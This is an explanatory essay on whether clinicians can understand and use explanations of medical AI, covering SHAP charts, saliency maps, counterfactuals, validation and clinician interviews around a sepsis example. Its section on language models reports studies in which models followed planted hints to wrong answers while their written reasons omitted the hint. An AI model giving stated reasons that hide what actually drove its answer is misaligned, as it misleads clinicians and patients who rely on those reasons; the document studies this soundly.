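# Whether clinicians can understand and use explanations of medical AI, and how to test this before deployment

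## What an explanation of a medical AI is and how it can fail a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or advice while they decide on a patient's care. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists alerts, reminders, sets of standard orders, summaries of a patient's data and help with diagnosis as examples. Some of these systems apply rules that anyone can read, such as one that triggers a warning when a new prescription clashes with a drug the patient already takes. Others use models fitted to the records of many past patients, and the calculation behind a single risk score can be too complex even for the developers to follow.

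Developers therefore often show an explanation next to the score, meant to tell the user why the model gave that score. Most explanations in medicine are post hoc, which means that a separate method computes them afterwards for a model that people cannot interpret directly.

Developers add explanations partly because they hope to persuade clinicians to use their systems. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, describe the usual argument that explanations could help clinicians trust a system when it deserves trust, and that hospitals would then adopt it. After reviewing 82 user studies, they still consider the practical value of explanations unproven. Explanations could also improve safety, since a doctor who sees what drove a score may notice that it rests on a typing error. Outside bodies ask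 for explanations too. Farah, Murris and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies*, reviewed seven guidelines for judging medical AI and found that they called for models or outputs that people can understand, but offered no method for measuring this. US law exempts decision support from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that professionals can independently review the basis of its advice.

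Developers have seldom asked clinicians what they think of AI explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies with AI explanations. Almost half did not evaluate the explanations at all, and only 11% drew on feedback from health professionals.

### One sepsis alert, explained in several ways

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It can kill quickly and its early signs are vague, so hospitals have long wanted software that detects it early. The FDA authorised one such tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. In May 2026, Bayesian Health became the first company to get FDA clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). Many earlier tools had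 run without FDA review.

In an invented example, a 78-year-old woman had bowel surgery three days ago. She is breathing fast, and her blood lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, is high. An alert puts her risk of sepsis at 31%, compared with the model's average prediction of 10%.

**SHAP** splits one prediction into a contribution from each input variable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method, and clinicians usually meet it as a bar chart. The bars start at the average and add up to the patient's own score, here in percentage points:

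10 (average) + 12 (lactate) + 5 (age) + 4 (breathing rate) = 31

The 12 for lactate is an average. SHAP starts with none of the patient's values, reveals them to the model one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The order matters when two variables reinforce each other. Suppose lactate raises the prediction from 10% to 20% when it is revealed first, but from 12% to 26% when the model already has the breathing rate, because the two are more alarming together than separately. SHAP averages lactate's effect over every possible order, and here the mean of the 10-point and 14-point rises is 12.

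| Order in which the model receives the values | Lactate adds | Age adds | Breathing rate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| lactate, age, breathing rate | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| lactate, breathing rate, age | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| age, lactate, breathing rate | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| age, breathing rate, lactate | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| breathing rate, lactate, age | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| breathing rate, age, lactate | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| **Mean (the SHAP value)** | **12** | **5** | **4** |

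Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing up the score satisfies three conditions at once. The contributions and the average must add up to the model's output, an absent variable must get zero, and a variable must not lose credit when the model changes to depend on it more. But the proof assumes a rule for what the model predicts while a value is still hidden, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, stresses that the choice of rule matters. A developer might fill in the hidden value using patients in general or only patients who resemble this one in other ways, so the same model can produce different bars for the same woman.

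A doctor can also read too much into the chart. They might subtract the lactate bar and conclude that the score would be 19% without the lactate result. In the table it would be 17%, because lactate adds 14 points when it comes last. The bars also don't show what made the patient ill. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* notes that a SHAP value shows which way a variable shifts the prediction from the model's baseline and has no causal meaning. Published models use the same layout with real patients. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, one intensive care patient had a predicted risk of death of 84%, and SHAP attributed 31 points of that to the ratio of two blood proteins, CRP and albumin.

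**A saliency map** is a heatmap over an image that marks the regions that most affected the model's output. It was by far the most common form of explanation in radiology when van der Velden (2023) surveyed the field in *Explainable AI*. If the sepsis system also read the woman's chest X-ray, the map might colour the base of her right lung, where pneumonia could be the source of an infection. The doctor would still have to work out what the model had found there. A sepsis alert mostly uses tables of numbers. For these, the nearest equivalent is a display of the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in a given step. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses them, along with SHAP, to identify the variables and time periods that the model weighted most.

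**An example-based explanation** shows similar past cases, or parts of them. The screen might list the five earlier patients whose values were closest to hers and show that two of them had sepsis. The format is familiar because doctors also reason from remembered cases. But they must still judge whether the patients are similar in the ways that matter, since one with the same lactate and breathing rate but no recent surgery may be a poor guide.

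**A counterfactual** states what would have to be different for the model's output to change, for example that the risk would be 16% if her lactate were normal. This sounds like advice. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about a heart failure warning system, and the staff liked counterfactuals because they pointed towards action. The study's conclusion is more guarded, because a counterfactual describes the model. Lowering the patient's lactate would lower the score but might do nothing to treat an infection.

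**Written reasons** come from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Given the woman's record, a model might write that fast breathing and a high lactate three days after bowel surgery suggest a leak at the join in the bowel, and that a scan would show whether there is one. This form of explanation is the most like a note from a colleague, but the text is generated, and the model may have reached its answer in a different way from the one it describes.

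### Explaining one output and documenting a model

All of these forms concern one output for one patient. A model card is a document that describes the model's purpose, training data, validation, and limits, and it is the same for every patient. The California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

An example in the FDA's guidance shows the difference between inadequate documentation and inadequate explanation. In the example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers report that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but the documentation gives no breakdown by site, breast density or ethnicity, so a doctor cannot tell whether the results apply to her own patients. The explanation is also inadequate because it gives no information on the key variables behind each recommendation. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. The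 makers also do not disclose which parts of the record the software used. Because of these omissions, a professional cannot review the basis of the advice, and the FDA would regulate the software as a device.

US rules on documentation are loosening. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 items of information about it, including who built and paid for the tool, its known risks and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A rule that the government finalised in October 2026 eliminates this model card requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). When ONC, the agency responsible, proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals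 health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The FDA sets separate requirements for tools it authorises as devices. For sepsis software like the ImmunoScore, it requires labelling that covers the validation data, groups of patients for whom the tool may work less well, and situations in which it may not perform as expected (FDA, 2024).

### What the doctor may still want to know

A doctor who reads the woman's SHAP chart correctly may still not know whether she has sepsis. If the model's percentages are accurate, about 69 of every 100 patients with this score do not have sepsis and will not develop it, and the doctor cannot tell from the chart whether she is one of them. Lactate also rises after a seizure or when the liver is failing.

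She also has to decide what to do, if anything. She could start antibiotics now, take blood cultures and wait, order a scan, or call the surgeon back, but the chart lists none of these options. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They found a similar mismatch between the clinicians, who stressed how to use and act on an output, and the experts, who focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures.

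The bars also don't show whether the model works well for a patient like this one. They would look just as tidy if the training data had contained no one over 75, or if the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples. A model card may help with the first problem, since it can report results by age group, but it can't help with a sample mix-up.

### Four separate failures

An explanation can fail a clinician in at least four ways, which are worth separating because they need different fixes. In medical imaging, Van der Velden describes guidelines that make similar distinctions, scoring explanations separately on understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness and two other criteria, and reports that none of 16 common heatmap techniques met all five. Each case below involves only one kind of failure.

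**The explanation is unfaithful.** A faithful explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Suppose a language model rates the woman's risk as high and writes that her lactate and breathing point to infection, but the rating was based on an order for blood cultures in her record, a sign that another doctor already suspected sepsis. The explanation is clear and relevant to what to do next, and her doctor reads it carefully. But it leads the doctor to treat the rating as a second opinion when it only repeats the other doctor's suspicion. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts experiments in which hints in the question influenced a model's answers but its explanations never mentioned them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gave several models 150 medical exam questions and tested whether the concepts they cited had affected their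 answers. It found that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for wrong ones.

**The explanation is unintelligible.** An explanation is intelligible if the intended clinician reads it correctly. Here the SHAP chart reflects the model accurately, and it matters to the doctor because she suspects that the lactate result is a laboratory error and wants to know how much it contributes to the score. But she takes "+12" to mean that lactate is 12% above normal and concludes that it contributes little, although its bar is the largest on the screen. Mistakes like hers are avoidable. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026), 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other providers interpreted SHAP charts from real sepsis cases correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred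 the screen with the charts. The study did not test whether the charts would change how anyone treated a patient.

**The explanation is irrelevant.** A relevant explanation bears on a decision that the clinician has to make. This time the chart is faithful and the doctor fully understands it. It shows that the score depended mainly on lactate. She already knew the lactate was high, because she had ordered the test. She is trying to decide whether to send a frail patient back to surgery tonight, and nothing on the screen helps her decide. This may be a common failure in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of sepsis models, found explanations in 64 studies. The variables they highlighted were often clinically plausible, but few of the studies showed how an explanation would change what clinicians do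 or improve outcomes.

**Clinicians may not look at the explanation.** Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for a woman who had a seizure an hour ago, which would explain her high lactate. A chart explaining the alert would show that it rested mainly on that value, and the nurse on duty would understand this and hold off calling the emergency team. But the chart is behind a second click and the nurse has seven other patients, so she calls the team on the basis of the score alone. The FDA's guidance does not accept that software for urgent, time-critical decisions lets professionals review the basis of its advice, because they are unlikely to have enough time. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device however good its explanation is. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cites a survey on 362 sepsis alerts in which 30% of nurses and 9% of doctors and other providers said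 that an alert had led them to change a patient's care. The survey covered alerts, not explanations, but a clinician who dismisses an alert is unlikely to open the chart behind it.

### When an explanation persuades too well

An explanation can avoid all four failures and still do harm. Suppose instead that the patient takes drugs that suppress her immune system. She has sepsis, but her body cannot produce a fever and her lactate has not risen yet. The model gives her a risk of 4%, and the chart shows that her normal temperature took 4 points off the average risk and her normal lactate took off 2. The chart is faithful to the model, relevant to the decision about antibiotics, and medically plausible, and the doctor reads it correctly. The doctor had been uneasy about this patient, but the chart wrongly reassures her. She might have stayed more doubtful if she had seen only the 4%.

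To see whether this happens, researchers have to distinguish clinicians' trust in a system from their reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is a behaviour, the degree to which the system's output changes the clinician's decision, and researchers measure it separately.

The harm is over-reliance, which means following the system when one's own judgement is better. The FDA listed it among the risks of sepsis software in 2024, alongside misreading the results. Over-reliance can also go unnoticed when average accuracy is good. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps diagnosed more accurately than those who worked with an unexplained system, but overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

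## Arguments and technical tests on whether explanations can serve clinicians

In 2021, two papers developed scattered doubts about explanations of medical AI into a case against them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that the available methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) cautioned in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* against requiring explanations of black-box models, because developers could meet such a requirement only with post hoc explanations.

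The case against relying on explanations rests on three premises. First, post hoc explanations often fail to reflect the model. Second, even a faithful explanation may show which part of the data mattered without showing how the model used it. Third, knowing why a model gave an output is not a reason to believe the output. Researchers can test the first premise in the laboratory without clinicians, but the other two depend more on argument.

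### Whether explanations reflect the model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who wants high-stakes decisions to use models that people can read directly, argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that science makes good use of idealisations and simulations that are strictly false. This seems right but incomplete. A SHAP chart leaves out most of a model and can still be an accurate average of how the model responds. But some methods may leave out far more than others, or get the model wrong, and only tests can show which ones do.

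The best-known test works on a neural network's weights, the numbers that the network adjusts during training and that hold everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map which explains a network ought to change when someone destroys those numbers. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network.
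2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, recompute the map, and carry on until no learned weight is left.
4. After each round, measure how similar the new map is to the original. One way is to rank the pixels by importance in both maps and correlate the rankings, so that 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

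By the end the network can no longer distinguish birds from buses, so a map that still looks the same can't have been showing what the network had learned about birds.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps did change for the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, and for Grad-CAM, a common choice for medical heatmaps. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input were harder to judge by eye. After several rounds of randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird but no longer showed which pixels counted for the model's answer and which counted against it. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the shape of the image shows through. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model,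 produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and checked whether the maps differed from those of properly trained networks. In their medical example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it did not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

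These tests are easy to pass. A method that produced meaningless speckle would pass the first one if the speckle changed with the model's weights. Developers still use this weight test, and they can read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that they show what the model uses in the image. The test can rule out a bad method, but it can't confirm that a method's maps show what the model uses.

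Another approach is to compare the maps with what experts see. In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published a benchmark of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. It tested how reliably the maps could pick out signs of ten common conditions, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that all seven methods did significantly worse than radiologists. One of them was Grad-CAM, which had passed the weight test, so passing that test does not ensure that a method points to the right place.

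When a map misses a lesion, that is a serious failure for a doctor who uses it to find the disease, but it is ambiguous evidence about whether the map is faithful to the network. Either the method misrepresents the network, or the network relied on something else, such as a marker that a technician left on the film. In the second case the map is accurate, and the doctor needs to see it.

A well-placed heatmap is also ambiguous, because it looks convincing whether or not the diseased area it highlights drove the model's output. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, and rated their clinical plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. But the review covered only images that the model had classified correctly.

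Explanations can also be unstable. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), FDA researchers Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues tested two heatmap methods on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of them with a lesion whose exact position was known. They varied the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images. The model's accuracy stayed stable, but the heatmaps shifted noticeably, so a radiologist might see a different explanation for the same breast after a lower-dose scan. However, one of the rotations was 50 degrees, far more than a patient would move by accident. A model can also keep the same accuracy while working differently on altered images, in which case a faithful heatmap should change.

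### When methods disagree about the same case

If two explanations of the same output conflict, at least one seems to be wrong, and conflicts are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, although practitioners widely treat the methods as interchangeable. Agreement can be even lower in medical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five methods to a language model that sorts abstracts of medical papers. The two methods that agreed most, SHAP and LIME, had an average overlap of 0.31, where 1 is full agreement. In one example, the five explanations had no word in common.

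LIME can give different explanations for the same patient. It makes many slightly altered, partly random copies of the patient's data, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a small change in this sampling can change the explanation.

Two explanation methods often disagree because they compute different things. Suppose that a sepsis score stops rising once lactate passes a certain level, and that a patient is far above it. A method that measures the effect of a small change in lactate correctly gives it no weight, while SHAP, which compares the score with and without the lactate value, correctly gives it a large contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checking that the methods explain the same output at the same level of detail and treat hidden values in the same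 way, and measuring how much of the gap is approximation error, before calling a disagreement real.

These checks help researchers more than they help doctors. A doctor on the ward sees one chart, labelled as the reason for the score, and cannot tell which question it answers or what another method would have shown.

Agreement between explanation methods might help doctors judge when to trust the model. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared heatmaps from three methods on images of malaria parasites and found a moderate average overlap of 0.58. The model identified the species correctly in 73.8% of cases when none of the methods supported its prediction and in 89.5% when all three did. However, agreement added only modestly to what the model's confidence score already showed, and the data came from a single public collection.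 A developer would have to show that doctors get useful information from the three heatmaps beyond what the confidence score provides.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

Written reasons are even less closely connected to the model's workings than heatmaps are. A heatmap method starts from the network's behaviour, whereas a language model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text. Researchers test these reasons by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

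*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 100 medical exam questions. Each model answered and gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out the quoted text for one step at a time and asked the question again. Removing the text changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. The researchers also report that removals helped more than they harmed, but overall accuracy fell slightly. Their claim compares the share of removals that corrected wrong answers with the share that spoiled right ones, and each model had given only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

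*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* ran a similar test on six models, most of them openly available, and found that 23.3% of the medical concepts the models cited affected their answers. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini listed the facial features among its reasons, but its answer stayed the same when they were removed from the question and changed when the heart defect was removed.

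Removal tests can make a model's stated reasons look less faithful than they are. A patient with pneumonia may have a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, and a model that uses all three will still answer "pneumonia" if one is removed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* raises this objection to the test by Afolabi and colleagues, because removing one step can't distinguish a step the model never needed from one that the rest of the question makes redundant.

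The tests can also overstate faithfulness. When the researchers reworded the newborn question without changing its clinical content, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on one of three versions. Some of the answer changes after a removal may therefore come from the new wording. This could help explain the finding that reasons for correct answers were less faithful than reasons for wrong ones. Models tend to be less confident on questions they get wrong, so they may change those answers after almost any edit, and the test would count this as faithfulness.

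*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, and it warned hospitals against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% figure is weaker evidence of differences between models than it seems, because models that answered the same question repeatedly had only about 3% to 14% overlap with their own earlier concepts. Either the models give new reasons each time, or the measure counts different wordings of the same reason as different reasons.

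Hints give cleaner evidence because the researchers know what they added. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Gemini | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

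A doctor who read ChatGPT's or Gemini's reasons would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. Claude's explanations were more open about the hint, but it followed the hint about as often. Real patient records rarely state the answer so explicitly, but they contain subtler hints, like the order for blood cultures in the sepsis example. The experiment used only explicit hints, so it doesn't show how often subtler ones have the same effect.

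Researchers have no agreed measure for settling the question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so every test uses a proxy, and the results vary across tasks and models. The first premise therefore holds for some saliency methods and much model-written reasoning, but not for all post hoc explanations, since some clearly do respond to what the model has learned.

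### Where the model looked and what it saw

Suppose the heatmap for the woman with suspected sepsis faithfully marks the base of her right lung. The map could look the same whether the model responded to pneumonia, lung tissue that collapsed after her operation, fluid, or the edge of a drain.

Ghassemi and colleagues argued that users guess what the model found in the area a saliency map highlights, and that they tend to guess in the model's favor. A doctor who would look for pneumonia in that area assumes that the model found pneumonia there. The map then seems to confirm her reasoning, although it shows only a location. Rudin makes the same complaint, that a saliency map explains only where the network is looking.

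A SHAP chart names a variable instead of a place in an image, so clinicians have less to guess. But Afolabi and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME do not reveal the associations a model has learned either. A large bar for age does not show whether the model is using age as a proxy for frailty, for the drugs older people take, or for more frequent testing.

Some evidence suggests that people are too easily satisfied by explanations. Hatherley and colleagues, who set out the critics' case before answering it, cite an experiment in which empty explanations, with no information about the system's reasons, produced similar levels of reported trust to real ones. They also cite work suggesting that explanations may not expose a model that relies on an irrelevant pattern in its data. If so, a doctor could examine an explanation carefully and still wrongly assume that the model had good reasons for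 its output.

They answer that a user can understand a system without knowing how it works inside, as long as she can predict what it will do. They call this functional understanding. In an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when the input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions is better able to decide how much weight to give a score and to explain to the patient how she used it.

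The appeal to functional understanding works better for tabular data than for images. A doctor can easily imagine the same patient with a normal lactate, and a SHAP chart gives her a rough idea of how the score would change. It is much harder to imagine a slightly different shadow at the base of a lung, and a saliency map doesn't show how that would change the model's output. So functional understanding is a fair reply to the second premise for SHAP charts on a few familiar variables, but the critics are mostly right about saliency maps.

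### Explaining an output and justifying it

A doctor who wants to know the woman's risk might understand exactly why the model put it at 31% and still have no reason to think the figure is right, because the explanation only describes how the model reached it.

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) distinguish three meanings of justification. A belief is justified if good evidence or a reliable method supports it. A decision is justified if it fits the right values. One person justifies a decision to another by offering reasons the other can follow.

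The paper's main concern is the patient's values. In its example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live to see the birth of her granddaughter in six months. Her doctor would choose chemotherapy, but an algorithm that aims for the most years of life, weighted by their quality, recommends palliative care. Even if the algorithm reliably finds the best option by that measure, Alice doesn't know whether the recommendation suits her. It may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause severe suffering, in which case she might not want it, or that she would die before the birth either way. A list of the variables that drove the recommendation would not show how it relates to what she cares about. The paper concludes that greater transparency supplies the wrong sort of information, and describes a hypothetical AI that would set out its value judgements so that doctor and patient could discuss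 them.

Rigorous validation addresses doubts about accuracy more directly than explanations do. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended validating models on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, instead of requiring explanations. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

Validation shows how often a model is right across a group of patients, which no explanation can do. But it doesn't show whether the model is right about a particular patient. If a nurse types a lactate of 1.2 as 12, a model that has been accurate for thousands of patients may still be wrong about this one. An explanation could help by drawing the doctor's attention to the lactate value, but a simple warning about implausible values would catch the same mistake. Anyone who argues that explanations are needed in addition to validation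 has to find errors that doctors can spot with an explanation and would otherwise miss.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post hoc explanations with what they call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias, and how they involved the people who would use it. They do not claim that a post hoc explanation can justify an output by itself. Developers could add reliability figures and a list of known weaknesses. A doctor who followed or overruled the system could then defend her choice with more than a score. That seems plausible, but most of the support for her choice would come from validation and documentation, and it is unclear how much the post hoc explanation adds.

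### Explanations built for the wrong reader

The computer scientist Tim Miller argues that AI researchers build explanations for themselves, relying on their own sense of what a good explanation is instead of on evidence about the people who will use it. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes research showing a similar problem in medicine. Developers stressed whether people could interpret the model, while clinicians wanted to know whether the output made clinical sense, which led to tension over how useful SHAP was.

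An explanation designed for clinicians in general may not suit every specialty. European developers are working on a model to detect cachexia, a potentially fatal wasting syndrome, in people with lung cancer before symptoms appear. The model uses PET/CT scans, and its planned explanation lists measurements of particular muscles, organs and fat deposits. Researchers showed a mock-up, a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient, to 13 clinicians who deal with the syndrome. Seven said they were familiar with the features, but some of those seven knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the chart to judge whether the model was right. The only two who said they could both worked in nuclear medicine, which handles such scans.

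In an argument published in 2025, the researchers described explanations like this as hyper-selective, meaning that even experts in neighbouring fields cannot use them. In this case, those experts included the oncologists and palliative care doctors who see the patients and would have to tell them why they need treatment. A nuclear medicine specialist could check the chart and pass on the result, but one such specialist expected colleagues to read mainly the conclusion of a report.

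Thirteen interviews about one unfinished tool cannot show how common this is, but the cause is general. Developers usually choose a model's input variables to make its predictions as accurate as possible. When an explanation lists those variables, that choice also determines which specialists can check the explanation.

### Holding AI to a human standard

Hatherley and colleagues also accuse the critics of a double standard. A consultant's stated reasons for a diagnosis may not match how she reached it. Human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet clinicians rely on them every day. It is hard to see why an imperfect explanation should be worthless just because it comes from a machine.

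The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect faithfulness, but a weaker reason to accept unfaithful explanations. A doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions and learn over the years whose judgement to rely on. A footnote in the same paper also partly supports the critics. It describes a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is actually worried about their own role. Lack of money is a good reason, but the manager would still say no if the money became available. A doctor who acts on a model's stated reasons can face the same problem. If the model cites the lactate but relied on the order for blood cultures, correcting a wrong lactate value will hardly change the score.

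In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) weighed the criticisms of explanations and concluded in favour of them. Their most practical argument is that explanations can improve decisions even when they only approximate the model. They cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. But they also acknowledge studies in which explanations made people and AI perform worse together, or strengthened automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information. They think design can reduce these risks, for instance by making doctors record their own judgement first or wait thirty seconds before the AI's advice appears.

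The defence shows that unfaithful explanations can sometimes be useful, but not that any particular explanation helps. Hatherley and colleagues themselves ask for more research into when explanations help.

### What a perfect fidelity score leaves out

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites an argument by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg that researchers can evaluate an explanation's faithfulness without human judgement, but need human judgement to evaluate how convincing it is to a reader. A developer can therefore run technical tests of faithfulness overnight on every new version of a model without recruiting doctors.

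For the same reason, fidelity tests can't show whether a doctor understands the explanation. The sepsis chart on which the doctor misread "+12" may have had a perfect fidelity score, and its score would be the same if the labels were in a language she doesn't speak. Even if the cachexia chart had matched its model exactly, it would not have taught an oncologist how to interpret the size of a particular muscle.

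Greater fidelity can make an explanation harder to use. A chart of sixty variables may reflect a complex model better than a chart of five, but few doctors would read all of it on a night shift. Lago and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which people shown a more elaborate visual explanation took 140% longer to process it and answer questions than people shown ordinary heatmaps.

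Their own framework scores explanations on consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, where usefulness is the effect on how well people perform their task. They demonstrated the first three on the synthetic mammograms, but measuring usefulness needs an experiment with people.

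## What clinicians say they need in interviews and surveys

The simplest way to find out what clinicians need is to ask them, and developers can do this before they build anything. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an unexpected alarm warning that a patient's heart was about to stop. The emergency clinicians imagined a score that put a patient who looked well into a high-risk group. The interviewers asked how they would check the warning and what they would want to know about the system.

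The clinicians mainly saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Developers usually want to show how the model reached its output, but a doctor who has called the emergency team to a patient who looks fine needs to give the team a reason. The clinicians therefore wanted to see variables that made medical sense and fitted evidence-based practice. They also wanted to know what the model had missed, such as part of the patient's history, and they would accept a less accurate model if they could see why it fell short.

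Doctors may also have to justify their decisions in court. Fear of malpractice claims already leads some to order extra tests or refer patients to specialists. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that little research had explored how legal risk affects what doctors want to know from an AI system.

### The forms of explanation they prefer

The Toronto clinicians repeatedly asked which variables had led to the model's output for the individual patient. They wanted to compare the model's reasoning with their own, especially when the two differed. They also regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and suggested that the system could alert them only when its certainty was very high, because they already had too many alarms. Intensive care clinicians wanted to see which changes in the patient's condition had led to the prediction.

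The clinicians found similar past cases less appealing. They thought such cases could help with diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where they have little time. They also doubted that a system could choose the right cases, since two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. Some wanted to see similar patients to learn which treatments those patients had received and how they fared, but this information would not explain the model's output.

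Haas and colleagues showed their 15 heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of the same prediction. Twelve ranked SHAP first, and counterfactuals came second on average. Anchors, a method that gives a short rule under which the model makes its prediction, came last. The rule named only two blood values, and ten of the 15 found it too simple. One complained that they already knew it.

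The participants' comments suggest that clinicians want an explanation to fit what they know and also tell them something new. Ten participants said the SHAP chart matched their reasoning. One had expected it to rank NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as the most important value. But the participants criticised Anchors for telling them what they already knew. Whether an explanation matches a doctor's expectations is also a poor test of the prediction, because a model can weigh the expected variables and still be wrong about the patient.

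Participants could also like an explanation without understanding it at first. Although the interviewers had briefly introduced each method, six participants initially read the three rows of the counterfactual display as measurements of one patient over time, when each row was a separate scenario. Seven were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as what a SHAP value is. One cardiologist warned that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give an inappropriate transfusion.

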